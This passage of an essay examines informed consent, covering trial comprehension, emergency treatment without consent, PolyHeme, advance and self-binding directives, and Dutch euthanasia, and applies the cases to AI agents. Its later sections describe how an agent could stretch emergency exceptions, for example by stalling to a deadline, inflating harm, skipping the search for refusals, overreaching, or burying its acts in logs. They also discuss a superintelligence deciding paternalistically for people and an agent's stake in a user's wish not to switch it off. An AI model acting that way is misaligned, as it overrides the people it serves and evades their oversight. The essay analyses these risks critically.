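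Averages also hide large differences between studies. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) reviewed 14 studies in which the share of people who understood randomisation ranged from 10 to 96 per cent. Asking people whether they have understood is evidently a poor check. In an Argentinian study of 105 patients, 51.4 per cent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high on a test of it.

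Some of these results may reflect poor memory. Researchers in one study questioned people up to five years after they had signed, and someone who had forgotten the word "placebo" by then may have known it when signing. But forgetting can't explain all of the results. In a South African study, researchers questioned parents within an hour of the consent process, and only 65.1 per cent knew that taking part was voluntary.

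Better explanations help up to a point. James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of different methods in 2004 and found that spending more time talking with each participant improved understanding most reliably, while videos and redesigned forms did less. Christine Grady and colleagues later compared a short form with a standard one in a large HIV trial and found that people understood the short one about as well. That is a good reason to shorten forms, even though it doesn't improve understanding. In *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences*, a study of research on diabetes in pregnancy, every participant understood random allocation, so most people can understand the idea.

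Language models can provide long conversations cheaply. In 2023 Hannah Decker and colleagues found that a chatbot's descriptions of common operations were easier to read, more complete and more accurate than surgeons' own. But they assessed only the documents, not how well patients understood them, and the short form in the HIV trial suggests that an easier text doesn't always improve understanding.

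### Protection from lies and threats

If valid consent requires understanding, a great many trial participants haven't validly consented. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska more or less accept this, and call current practice ethically questionable. In *Some Limits of Informed Consent* (2003), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that the purpose of consent is to assure people that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She considers complete consent an illusion, because agreeing to an act under one description doesn't mean agreeing to everything that follows from it. She would let people control how much information they receive and change their minds later.

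This fits the way people sensibly behave. A patient who tells her surgeon "I trust you, spare me the details" has made a decision, and nobody has tricked her. It is less clear what O'Neill's view implies for the lung cancer patients. Nobody lied to them, but a researcher who knows that a patient thinks her doctor chose her group, and doesn't correct her because she might leave the trial, comes close to deceiving her.

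Some trials fail O'Neill's test as well. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe, 85 per cent of urban participants but only 21 per cent of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary. In another study, 10 per cent of participants thought their own doctor would mind if they dropped out. People who don't know they can refuse have no assurance against coercion, even if nobody intends to coerce them.

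### Outcomes that people can't judge beforehand

Montgomery's obstetrician could have told her the chance that the baby would get stuck, but nobody could have told her what being a mother would be like for her. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul uses having a first child as her main example of a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something she couldn't have learned any other way and may also change what she cares about.

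This is a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, in which a person multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

> expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

Statistics may supply the probabilities, but Paul argues that a woman who has never had a child can't work out v, how good life as a mother would be for her, by imagining it. If motherhood changes her preferences, it's also unclear whether v should reflect what she wants now or what she will want afterwards.

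She could ask other parents, but Paul thinks this would help less than it seems to, because their answers may not hold for her, and because a person who chooses a life by looking up an average has stopped deciding from her own point of view. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover what that life is like. This seems a reasonable way to choose, and a person can consent to making that discovery. If consent required knowing what an outcome would be like, nobody born deaf could consent to an implant that might let them hear.

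### Decisions that no human can follow

A prospective parent at least knows roughly what will happen. Suppose an AI system designs a treatment that would rebuild a sick woman's immune system. It predicts that she will live much longer and change in other ways that it can't explain in terms she or any doctor could follow.

The system could refuse to treat her. A rule against acts whose important consequences she can't grasp would protect her from agreeing to a disaster. But patients already accept general anaesthetics, although scientists don't fully understand how they work, because long experience shows what usually happens. The rule should therefore cover only acts whose effects nobody can follow, and allow treatments that have familiar effects even if their mechanisms are obscure. Even then, refusing to treat the woman with the failing immune system isn't neutral if she will die untreated.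 Lady Hale made a similar point about pregnancy when she observed that once a woman is pregnant, leaving the baby inside her is not an option.

She could consent to a procedure instead of an outcome. Doctors might give her a small dose, check her memory and personality after a month, and continue only if both were unchanged. Trial participants do something similar when they agree to be assigned a drug at random. She would have to understand the procedure, and the figures on randomisation show that this takes effort. A worse problem is that the checks cover only harms that someone thought to look for. If the treatment changed her in a way that nobody had tested for, O'Neill's point would apply, since agreeing to a procedure isn't agreeing to everything it leads to.

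She could also rely on an adviser, as patients do when they ask their doctor to decide what they need to hear. Since no human understands the treatment, the adviser would have to be another AI system. She could check its past predictions even if she couldn't follow its reasoning, and consult several systems built by different people. But their record on ordinary cases might be weak evidence of how reliable they are on this one, and they might all make the same mistake. An adviser that reduced ten options to four would also make much of the decision for her.

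The remaining option is to let the more capable party decide, which a commenter on Kumar's post about consent and power supports in some cases. The commenter argues that consent assumes each person is the best available judge of their own good. In the commenter's view, this is almost always true among adult humans but wouldn't be if there were a superintelligence that cared about the person. The commenter would want such a system to offer people choices they can understand, but also to keep them away from dangers too complex for them to judge.

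Another commenter brought in a distinction that the AI researcher Richard Ngo draws in *Moral strategies at different capability levels*:

| Attitude | What one cares about | Whom it mainly suits |
|---|---|---|
| Care | The other's welfare, as one sees it oneself | Those much less capable, such as infants and animals |
| Cooperation | The other's ability to reach their own goals | Those about equally capable |
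| Deference | Obeying the other | Those much more capable, if they are trustworthy |

If a superintelligence applied this scheme to people, it would treat them with care, and their consent would matter less. Kumar found the scheme useful but was very wary of the idea that care is the right attitude towards the less capable, because it invites paternalism. Ngo would value welfare for its own sake but still follow strong cooperative principles as a means, partly because he has to keep dealing with other people. That reason would be weaker for a system that had little to gain from dealing with anyone.

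The first commenter's premise is also doubtful. McLellan knew far more about childbirth than Montgomery did, and the court still left the choice to Montgomery. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, quoted in *Autonomy*, wrote that self-rule must include a right "to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly". On that view, a person has the right to decide about her body because it is hers, no matter how well someone else might manage it.

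The commenter could answer that capacity depends on the decision, and that nobody has the capacity to decide about a treatment that no human can understand. This is a better argument, but it isn't enough, because the woman may be unable to judge the treatment and still be able to decide whether to leave the matter to the system, which is a much easier question. If she shares the commenter's wish, she can authorise the system in advance to keep her away from such dangers. If she would rather take her chances, the system doesn't have that authorisation, even if it is the better judge.

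## Unconscious patients and predicted wishes

The woman with the failing immune system could at least say whether she wanted to leave the decision to the machine, but an unconscious stranger who is bleeding to death can't express any wishes. If a transfusion will probably save him and nobody knows who he is, doctors may give it without asking.

On 30 June 1979 an ambulance brought Georgette Malette to the hospital in Kirkland Lake, Ontario, in much the same state. The car her husband was driving had hit a truck, and the crash had killed him. A nurse found a card in her purse, written in French and signed but neither dated nor witnessed. On it, Malette identified herself as a Jehovah's Witness and refused blood under any circumstances, though she accepted substitutes such as saline. David Shulman, the doctor on duty, knew what was written on the card but gave her blood when her blood pressure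 dropped sharply. Her daughter arrived about three hours later and signed a document forbidding further transfusions, but he wouldn't stop. Malette recovered well and sued him.

The trial judge found that Shulman had treated her competently and might have saved her life, but still ordered him to pay her $20,000 for battery. The Ontario Court of Appeal's *Malette v. Shulman* (1990) upheld the award. Justice Robins explained that a doctor may treat someone without consent if three things are true:

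1. The patient can't decide, and nobody with legal authority to decide for her is available.
2. Waiting for consent would risk death or serious injury.
3. A reasonable person would consent, and this patient probably would too.

Some courts say that such a patient has given implied consent. Robins thought it more accurate to say that necessity gives the doctor a privilege to act, which seems right because the patient hasn't agreed to anything. The privilege depends on assuming that the patient would want help, and Malette's card ruled that out. An emergency therefore lets a doctor treat an unconscious patient unless she has already refused.

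Shulman had wondered whether Malette had left her faith, had signed the card under pressure from her family, or would have changed her mind on hearing that she might die. Robins accepted that evidence for any of these would have mattered, but there was none. A doctor can always imagine that an unconscious patient has changed her mind, so advance refusals would protect no one if doubt alone were enough to override them. Shulman also argued that Malette's refusal wasn't informed, because nobody had explained the risks to her in this emergency. Robins answered that she had written the card for situations in which nobody could explain the risks to her.

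According to Stonecipher (2007), in *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research*, an Illinois court held in 2006 that the emergency exception doesn't apply if the doctor has reason to believe the patient would decline. A prediction that the patient would refuse can therefore remove a doctor's permission to act. If she is awake and he can ask her, he can't rely on a prediction that she would agree.

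### Research on people who can't agree

Emergency research is harder to justify than emergency treatment, because it also aims to learn something for later patients, and chance may decide what each person gets. But without such research, doctors would keep using treatments that nobody had properly tested. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a "narrow exception" to informed consent in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). *Research Without Consent* (2003) reports that this exception and a matching rule from the health department ended an almost four-year halt in American resuscitation research.

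Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research*, an ethics committee called an institutional review board may approve a trial without everyone's consent only if it finds all of the following:

1. The patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are "unproven or unsatisfactory", and a trial is necessary to find out what works.
2. The patients can't consent, treatment has to start before anyone can consent for them, and researchers can't identify them in advance.
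3. The treatment might directly benefit these patients. Animal and other early studies support this, and the risks are reasonable given the patients' condition and the standard care.
4. Researchers couldn't practicably carry out the trial without the exception.
5. Researchers have defined how long the treatment has to work, and will use that time to look for a legal representative and, if possible, ask for consent.
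6. The board has approved a consent procedure for patients or representatives who can be asked.
7. Researchers will consult the communities where the trial takes place, publish their plans beforehand and their results afterwards, and have an independent committee monitor the data. If they can't reach a representative, they will try to ask a relative whether he or she objects.

Researchers must also tell the patient, or someone close to her, about the trial as soon as they can, and explain that she may leave it at any time.

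### PolyHeme in the ambulance and in the hospital

Northfield Laboratories, a company in Illinois, used this exception to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute made from human haemoglobin. It suits any blood type and keeps for more than a year, so ambulances could carry it. Most ambulances carried only saline, which replaces lost fluid but can't deliver enough oxygen. The trial enrolled people in shock from blood loss and randomly assigned them to get PolyHeme or saline on the way to hospital.

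At the hospital, patients in the saline group received blood if they needed it. Those in the other group continued to receive PolyHeme instead of blood, up to six units over 12 hours. Staff tried to get consent at this stage, but if nobody answered, the patient stayed in the trial.

Three ethicists, Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson, objected in an open letter that Senator Charles Grassley (2006) sent to the FDA. They supported testing PolyHeme in ambulances, which carried no blood. But hospitals had blood, the standard treatment for these patients, so the first condition no longer held there. The ethicists suspected that the 12 hours were meant to imitate a battlefield from which nobody could evacuate the wounded. In that case, injured civilians were taking an extra risk for the benefit of soldiers.

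Northfield replied that blood was unsatisfactory too, since patients who receive transfusions suffer more organ failure. The ethicists pointed out that the worst injured also receive the most blood, so the correlation doesn't show that transfusions cause organ failure. Northfield had better support from 1998 FDA guidance, which counted a treatment as unsatisfactory if experts didn't know whether the new one was at least as good. Stonecipher concludes that the trial may have complied with the guidance but not with any reasonable reading of the rule itself. If "unsatisfactory" covers every treatment that might be improved, the first condition excludes hardly anything.

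The ethicists seem to have the better argument. The typical journey to hospital took 26 minutes, according to *Human polymerized hemoglobin for the treatment of hemorrhagic shock*, which reports the results. For the remaining eleven hours or so, the researchers relied on an exception they had needed only because the ambulance had no blood.

Of the trial's 714 patients, 13.4 per cent of those assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6 per cent of the others. Duke Health's *Results of Blood Substitute Trial Show No Survival Advantage to Trauma Patients* describes the outcomes as similar because the difference wasn't statistically significant. But the figures are compatible with anything from about one percentage point fewer deaths with PolyHeme to eight or nine points more. The published results still described PolyHeme's balance of benefit and risk as favourable when blood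 is needed but unavailable. In a letter quoted in Northfield Laboratories' *Northfield Receives Complete Response Letter for PolyHeme(R) BLA* (2009), however, the FDA refused approval because PolyHeme had shown no benefit and carried a higher risk of significant adverse events.

A bad result doesn't prove that it was wrong to start the trial. *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey* reports that a later American trial under the same exception gave patients plasma in air ambulances, and their death rate was 9.8 percentage points lower. The trial changed nothing else about their care.

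### Bracelets that hardly anyone knew about

People who didn't want PolyHeme could ask for a bracelet to wear in case they were ever injured. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, they could do this by writing to a doctor or telephoning, according to Duke Health's *Blood Substitute Study to Proceed at Duke University Hospital*. The bracelet was supposed to work as Malette's card did, but she already knew that hospitals give transfusions, while people had to hear about the trial before they could ask for a bracelet.

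*Nonconsensual science* (Goodman, 2004) describes more than 20 steps that Loyola University's hospital near Chicago took to inform the public, including a website, a phone line, and leaflets in schools and churches. Even so, its public meetings drew between zero and five people on average. Most attendees were positive, but some were investors in the company.

Triner, Jacoby and colleagues (2008), in *Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment in Emergency Medical Research*, surveyed 497 patients and visitors at an emergency department during a local blood-substitute trial. Only 39 (8 per cent) had heard of the trial, and 19 could name a risk or a benefit. For the other 92 per cent, not wearing an opt-out bracelet was no evidence of agreement, because they didn't know there was a trial to refuse.

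Consultation can still be useful. Residents might, for example, have asked why the trial withheld blood in hospital. But a few people at a meeting can't waive the claims of everyone who might later be in a car crash nearby.

Asking patients afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem either. Relias Media's *Controversy Surrounds Exception from Informed Consent Enrollment* describes a survey of 317 patients and representatives after a trial of treatments for prolonged seizures. Ninety per cent were glad to have been included or were neutral about it, but 27 per cent disagreed with the decision to enrol them without asking. So at least some people must have been glad or neutral about being included and still objected to not being asked.

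### What someone would have said

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning that it was valuable. That doesn't entitle anyone to make him sell it at that price on Wednesday. His willingness to sell may show that the price once seemed fair to him, but he never gave up his right to the painting.

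David Enoch accepts part of this in *Hypothetical Consent* (2017), which separates two things that people value about autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say, and nonalienation is living by one's own deepest commitments. Hypothetical consent can't provide sovereignty, because the person hasn't decided anything, but it can matter for nonalienation.

Suppose two unconscious women need blood and neither carries a card. One would welcome it, while the other belongs to Malette's faith and would be horrified. Neither can make the decision, but a transfusion would fit the first woman's life and violate something central to the second's, so a doctor who can find out which is which has a good reason to do so. On this view, predicting an unconscious patient's wishes helps a doctor treat her according to her values, but the prediction doesn't count as a decision she has made.

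Presumed consent doesn't require predicting what any particular person would want. Since 2020, English law has treated most adults as willing to donate their organs after death unless they have said otherwise. Suppose a man would certainly have refused if asked, but never got round to registering an objection. The scheme still presumes that he consented, unless his family can tell the hospital what he thought. The lives an opt-out scheme saves may justify it, but that is an argument from benefit, not from consent. Silence is better evidence of what people want when they know about the scheme and can easily object, so the absence of a PolyHeme opt-out bracelet was very weak evidence that a patient was willing to be in the trial.

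### Relatives, statistics and a patient's old emails

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually ask a relative what she would have wanted. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler reviewed 16 studies that tested how well this works. Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined situations, and their representatives tried to guess the answers. The representatives were right 68 per cent of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them.

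Wendler and Annette Rid later proposed a patient preference predictor, a statistical tool that would estimate a patient's wishes from those of people similar to her in age, sex and other respects. It might well be right more often than relatives are, but accuracy isn't the only thing that matters. Imagine 100 similar patients, 80 of whom would refuse a ventilator and 20 of whom would want one:

| Who predicts | Right about the 80 who refuse | Right about the 20 who accept | Right overall |
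|---|---|---|---|
| A tool that goes by the majority | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Relatives who are right 68% of the time in both groups | about 54 | about 14 | 68 |

The tool makes fewer mistakes, but all of them affect people whose wishes differ from the majority's. Malette's wishes did, since most people in Kirkland Lake would presumably have accepted blood.

In 2024 Brian Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed a personalised version. They would train a language model on a patient's writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on her earlier medical decisions. The model could then help her relatives and doctors work out what she would have chosen. This answers the complaint that statistics about other people leave out her own reasons. If a Jehovah's Witness had lost her card, her letters might show that she would refuse blood, and under the Illinois ruling that could be enough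 to stop the doctor.

Using a model to predict an unconscious patient's wishes from her own words raises serious objections. People rarely write about ventilators, and what a woman tells her friends when healthy may be a poor guide to what she would accept when ill. The model would also give fluent reasons in something like her own voice, which a grieving family might find hard to doubt even when they were wrong. The model is difficult to test because the patients who need it can't say whether its predictions are right. Researchers can compare its predictions with the answers of people who can still speak, as the studies of relatives did, but people's answers about an imagined illness may change when the illness is real.

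Even a perfect test would show only that the model predicts well, not that the patient had made the decision it predicts.

### When asking is possible but inconvenient

These tools are for people who can't answer, but an AI agent will more often deal with people who can answer and would rather not be interrupted. In *Autonomy, consent and the “non-ideal” case*, the philosopher Hallvard Lillehammer imagines students raiding his bookshelf while he is away at a conference. He might have lent them the books if they had asked, but that doesn't make the raid legitimate. He still thinks hypothetical consent sometimes matters, for instance when someone is forgetful or distracted.

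Suppose a woman's household agent notices a burst pipe while she is on a flight and can't be reached. It is permitted to turn off the water. A week later, while she is in a meeting, someone offers a good price for her old bicycle, and the offer expires in an hour. The agent is 99 per cent sure that she would accept. It is still not permitted to sell the bicycle, because it can send her a message, and if she doesn't reply, at worst she misses a good sale.

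The agent can reduce the burden of constant messages without deciding for her. It can collect small questions and ask them together in the evening, or ask once for permission to sell things she no longer uses, at or above a minimum price. If she agrees, she gives a standing authorisation, which she can limit or withdraw. The agent can use a good prediction of her wishes to decide which questions are worth her time and which option to suggest first.

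### Five conditions and how an agent could stretch them

The cases support a narrow exception to the consent rule. A system may cross someone's boundary without consent if all five of these conditions hold:

| Condition | How an agent could stretch it |
|---|---|
| There is no time to ask | It waits until just before a deadline, then says it is too late |
| Delay risks serious harm | It counts a missed bargain, or a remote danger, as serious harm |
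| There is no known refusal | It doesn't look for one, or decides that an old one no longer applies |
| It does only what is needed | It turns off the water, then orders new pipes |
| It accounts for the act afterwards | It records the act in a log that nobody reads |

Some of these are easier to prevent than others. Designers can measure the time available from when the agent first noticed the problem, so that it gains nothing by waiting, and can require it to check for refusals before acting. *The SWiFT trial (Study of Whole Blood in Frontline Trauma)*, a British trial of transfusion under an emergency waiver, excludes anyone known to object to blood. But "known" has to include what a reasonable search would find. Shulman knew about Malette's card only because the nurse opened her purse.

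The limit to doing only what is needed has to apply throughout the emergency, because a permission that was justified at the start can continue after the reason for it has gone. This happened when PolyHeme patients reached a hospital that had blood. The household agent therefore has to hand the decision back to the woman once the water is off and her plane has landed.

Serious harm is the hardest condition to enforce against a very capable system. The system may foresee dangers that nobody else can see, and if its own forecast is enough, it can create an exception at any time. Shulman's judgement of the danger to Malette didn't rest on his word alone, because a surgeon also examined her and agreed that it was vital to keep up her blood volume. An agent's forecast needs a similar check by someone who doesn't depend on the agent for the evidence. When there is no time for a check, the agent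 should prefer a step that the person can reverse, such as turning off a tap. A transfusion can't be reversed, and the court could only award Malette money, nearly eleven years after the crash.

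## Self-binding directives and the right to withdraw

Georgette Malette used a card to refuse treatment in advance, and she was unconscious when the nurse found it, so she couldn't contradict it. Some people with bipolar disorder want to do the opposite and instruct doctors, while they are well, to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse at the time. This is called a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract. The second name comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he stays there even if he begs to be released.

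These directives are awkward for the consent rule because the same person says both yes and no, and the no is more recent.

### How a directive works in the Netherlands

The Netherlands is one of the few countries with a law on self-binding directives. It has had one since 2008, and the current version took effect in January 2020, according to *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023). *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* reports that Germany has no explicit provision for them.

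Suppose Eva, who has bipolar disorder, gives away her savings and refuses medication when she is manic. Under the Dutch government's *Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* (2018), the act on compulsory mental healthcare, she can make a directive if she is at least 16 and has the capacity to do so. She and the clinician responsible for her care write down:

- the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory treatment to prevent serious harm, such as three nights almost without sleep followed by large gifts of money
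- what treatment doctors may give her, and for how long at most
- when the compulsory treatment has to end
- how long the directive remains valid
- which relatives or friends to contact

An independent doctor or other approved expert confirms her capacity. Eva, the clinician and the medical director then sign the directive.

Doctors still need a judge's authorisation before they can use the directive. The Dutch government's *Memorie van toelichting*, an explanatory memorandum to a draft bill, says that doctors currently have to follow the ordinary procedure for compulsory care, though the directive completes some steps in advance. The bill would create a shorter procedure, in which an independent psychiatrist would check whether the circumstances Eva described had arisen and the judge would rule within three working days of receiving the request. Neither the medical director nor the prosecutor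 could depart from what she had written.

Eva can withdraw the directive early, but only through the same formalities required to make it. Slabbers adds in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg* that she must have capacity when she does so. Saying "I take it back" during an episode doesn't withdraw the directive if she lacks capacity. If she still has capacity, doctors should generally respect her refusal, unless her life is in acute danger or other people face a considerable risk of serious harm.

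An advance refusal can be weaker than this advance request. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* explains that Dutch doctors may override a psychiatric patient's written refusal if she meets the criteria for compulsory care. Such a patient therefore can't rely on a written refusal as Malette could.

Few people make these directives. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients who had one, 13 professionals and a policy expert. Most saw greater autonomy as the main benefit. A psychologist said that delaying one patient's medication could double the length of her stay in hospital. The policy expert had found that simply having a directive made some people feel secure enough to continue treatment voluntarily. But the researchers recruited the patients through professionals who worked with directives, so they may have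 missed people with worse experiences.

One psychiatrist valued being able to intervene before a patient met the ordinary test of serious harm. But the memorandum requires the clinician to check all the ordinary criteria as well as the directive. The act counts a considerable risk of harm as serious harm, so clinicians have some room to intervene early, but they can't do so based on the directive alone.

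### What people with bipolar disorder want

In 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a survey to 20,134 people, and 932 people with bipolar disorder completed it. In the results, 77 per cent thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13 per cent were undecided and 10 per cent were against it (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021, *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*).

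The researchers then analysed the reasons 565 of them gave. Of these, 82 per cent were in favour, and 89 per cent of the supporters said illness distorted their thinking. One supporter described giving staff permission to detain them and wrote, "It gives back the power to me." Among the 65 opponents, about half had practical worries, such as a directive going out of date, and 40 per cent thought their wishes when ill were still valid. One opponent wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and another opponent enjoyed being manic and felt happy and productive.

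Even counting carers, fewer than 6 per cent of the people on the mailing list responded. Respondents were first told that some people thought such statements were a good idea, and the question didn't mention force or detention. Most respondents were presumably well when they answered, so the survey mainly shows what people want before an episode rather than during one. But many had experienced compulsory treatment. Of the supporters who gave reasons, 36 per cent had experienced detention, compared with 25 per cent of the opponents. Many of these respondents want to be able to ask for involuntary treatment, which the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants to abolish.

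### Ulysses and the Russian nobleman

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster uses Ulysses as his model of self-binding. He argues that people bind themselves when they make one decision now so that they are more likely to carry out another later.

Eva has a good case for binding herself while she is well. She has capacity, she knows from experience what she does when manic, and she is acting on values she has held for years. But during the episode, nurses will hold her down and inject her, and her distress will be real whether or not she has the capacity to refuse.

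Ulysses can expect to be himself again once the ship has passed the Sirens, but Derek Parfit's example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) involves a lasting change. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that he will lose his ideals as he gets older, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit suggests that she might reasonably believe that her promise to the young man still binds her and that the older man can't release her from it.

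This is a poor argument for treating Eva against her will. The directive has authority only if manic Eva and well Eva are the same person, because otherwise Eva when well would have no more right to consent for her than a stranger would. The older nobleman also has capacity, and becoming more conservative isn't an illness. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that contracts for these patients are usually meant to apply even when the patient is probably still legally competent, which makes the patient's position more like the nobleman's. Most of the people Gergel and colleagues surveyed seemed to assume that doctors would use a directive only after the patient had lost capacity.

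The case for following Eva's directive is therefore strongest if she has lost capacity, will probably regain it, and can then say whether she still wants the directive.

### A euthanasia request in a nursing home

A woman with advanced dementia will not recover in this way. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) describes one such woman, a 74-year-old former teacher, under the fictitious name Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent 12 years in an institution with dementia. When doctors diagnosed Mrs Cornel with Alzheimer's disease in 2012, she signed a request to receive euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was still somewhat aware. In 2015 she changed the request to ask for euthanasia when she thought the time was right.

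The patient entered a nursing home in March 2016. At night she searched the corridors for her husband, and she told staff about 20 times a day that she wanted to die. But when the geriatrician, Marinou Arends, asked her three times whether to help her die, she never said yes. According to *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (Buijsen, 2022), she said more than once that things weren't that bad yet.

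Two independent doctors and the family agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably. Arends secretly put a sedative in her coffee. Mrs Cornel half rose while Arends was injecting the lethal drugs. Buijsen writes that the family helped hold her down, while Wijsbek and Nys say that her son-in-law gently laid her back. Arends thought the movement was a reflex.

A review committee found that Arends had not acted with due care, because the two versions of the request conflicted and she should have stopped when Mrs Cornel moved. Associated Press (2020) reported that prosecutors charged Arends, arguing that the patient might have changed her mind. A court in The Hague acquitted her.

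In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld that decision. It held that a doctor may follow a written request for euthanasia if the patient can no longer express her will because of advanced dementia, the request covers that situation, and she is suffering unbearably. The doctor may look beyond the wording to work out what the patient meant. Her later behaviour can rule out euthanasia if it shows that she isn't in the condition she described. But Buijsen reports that, under the ruling, what a patient says after losing the ability to form a will doesn't automatically withdraw her request.

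The Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020) explains that the appeal was "in the interest of the law", so the ruling gave guidance for future cases without changing the outcome for Arends. Buijsen criticises the court for relying on old parliamentary documents and never mentioning fundamental rights, including the right to life.

Wijsbek and Nys defend the ruling. They accept that Mrs Cornel was no longer the same person in Parfit's sense, but say she was the same human being, and that her request was about what should happen to that human being. She also hadn't given up her earlier values. Someone who starts using a wheelchair can reconsider and find life better than she feared, but severe dementia removes the ability to reconsider. They argue that in this case her values and her suffering supported the same decision.

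They find it harder to decide about a contented patient such as Margo, a woman with dementia whom Ronald Dworkin discusses. A medical student remembered her as one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin would put the values she had wanted to live by ahead of even her present pleasures.

Mrs Cornel still had her earlier values, but that doesn't show that her answers to Arends could be ignored. Her final wording also left the timing to her. Wijsbek and Nys suggest that she chose it because the Dutch medical association then required patients to confirm their requests. That is plausible, but it is a guess, and she couldn't correct it after her death. They also hold that refusing to end someone's life doesn't violate that person's autonomy. Waiting would therefore have respected Mrs Cornel's autonomy, though it would have prolonged her suffering.

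### What people can take back

In most other cases, people can withdraw consent whenever they like, because consent gives the other person no claim to go ahead. A contract does create a claim, so a woman who sells her bicycle must hand it over unless the buyer releases her from the sale. Even under a contract, courts rarely force people to carry out personal work, though a singer who refuses to perform may have to pay damages.

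Withdrawing consent can prevent an act that hasn't begun, as when a woman cancels an operation the day before. If she instead tells the surgeon to stop halfway through, while awake under local anaesthetic, he can't undo the cut. She has withdrawn her consent to the rest of the operation but probably still wants him to close the wound, and he can ask her.

Data can be harder to take back. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful, though the person can have the data erased if the organisation has no other legal basis for keeping it. But erasing data doesn't make readers forget what they have learned from it. People interviewed by van Melle and colleagues could have their data deleted only until the study was published.

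### "Do not let me cancel this tonight"

Suppose a woman is booked on an early flight to visit her sister. At six in the evening, she tells her AI agent, "Do not let me cancel this tonight." At eleven she tells it to cancel. What the agent should do depends on which theory it follows:

| Theory | If she is thinking clearly | If she is badly impaired |
|---|---|---|
| The latest instruction counts | Cancel | Cancel |
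| People can bind themselves, like Ulysses | Wait until morning | Wait until morning |
| Capacity decides | Cancel | Wait until morning |
| Settled values decide, as for Dworkin | Cancel if she has reconsidered | Wait if the visit fits her values |

Parfit's nobleman example is little help here, because she hasn't become a different person in five hours. The capacity theory protects her freedom to change her mind, but it makes her first instruction almost useless. She probably expected to be nervous but still capable at eleven, and wanted help anyway.

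The agent can give her some of that help by declining to cancel until morning, as long as she can still cancel on the airline's website. It is then withholding a service, as she asked. Changing her password to stop her would cross her boundary against her present wishes. Waiting does little harm only if she can still get a refund in the morning. If the refund period ends at midnight, the agent makes the decision for her by waiting.

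The agent can't treat the cancellation itself as evidence of impairment, because then she could never change her mind. It can ask whether she remembers the earlier instruction and what has changed since. "My sister has flu" is new information, while "I can't face it" may be what she predicted she would say. Confused messages are weak evidence that she is drunk or ill. She could help the agent by giving it the kinds of details Eva put in her directive, such as what to watch for, what it may do, when it must stop and whom to call.

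Dutch law also prevents care providers and their staff from acting as a patient's representative. An agent has a similar conflict of interest if its user says "don't let me switch you off" and later tries to switch it off, so it shouldn't be the one to decide that she lacks capacity.

### When consent ends but the agents continue

Even a clear withdrawal may not reach everyone acting on the original consent. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a workshop of 30 experts, who warned that one instruction can set off a long chain of actions that become harder to trace at each step. They also called for rules on who may suspend or revoke an agent's approval.

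Suppose a woman asks her agent to find a mortgage. It sends her payslips to a broker's agent, which forwards them to a lender's agent, which asks a fourth agent to check her credit. At noon she changes her mind and tells her own agent to stop. If each of the others relies on a permission for ten minutes after checking with the agent before it, they could continue for this long:

| Agent | Last check | Could continue until |
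|---|---|---|
| Broker's | Just before 12:00 with her agent | 12:10 |
| Lender's | Just before 12:10 with the broker's | 12:20 |
| Credit checker's | Just before 12:20 with the lender's | 12:30 |

With n handovers and a delay of T at each, an agent could keep acting for up to n × T after she withdraws. A credit check at 12:25 would lack her consent, even if the company running it had no way of knowing. Her agent could stop the delays from adding up by giving the permission a single expiry time, similar to the time limit in Haklidir's consent record, and renewing it every ten minutes. All three agents would then have to stop by 12:10. They could also check with her agent before every important act, but they would have to wait whenever it was offline.

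Stopping the agents doesn't bring back the payslips. When an organisation erases personal data, the GDPR requires it to tell everyone who received the data from it, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Each agent therefore needs a record of where it sent the data. Jenkins and colleagues note that such records can threaten privacy too. For example, a record that her payslips went to a lender for people with bad debts could reveal her financial troubles even after the lender deleted them. Her agent could reduce this risk by first sending only her approximate income, then sending her payslips only to a lender she has chosen.

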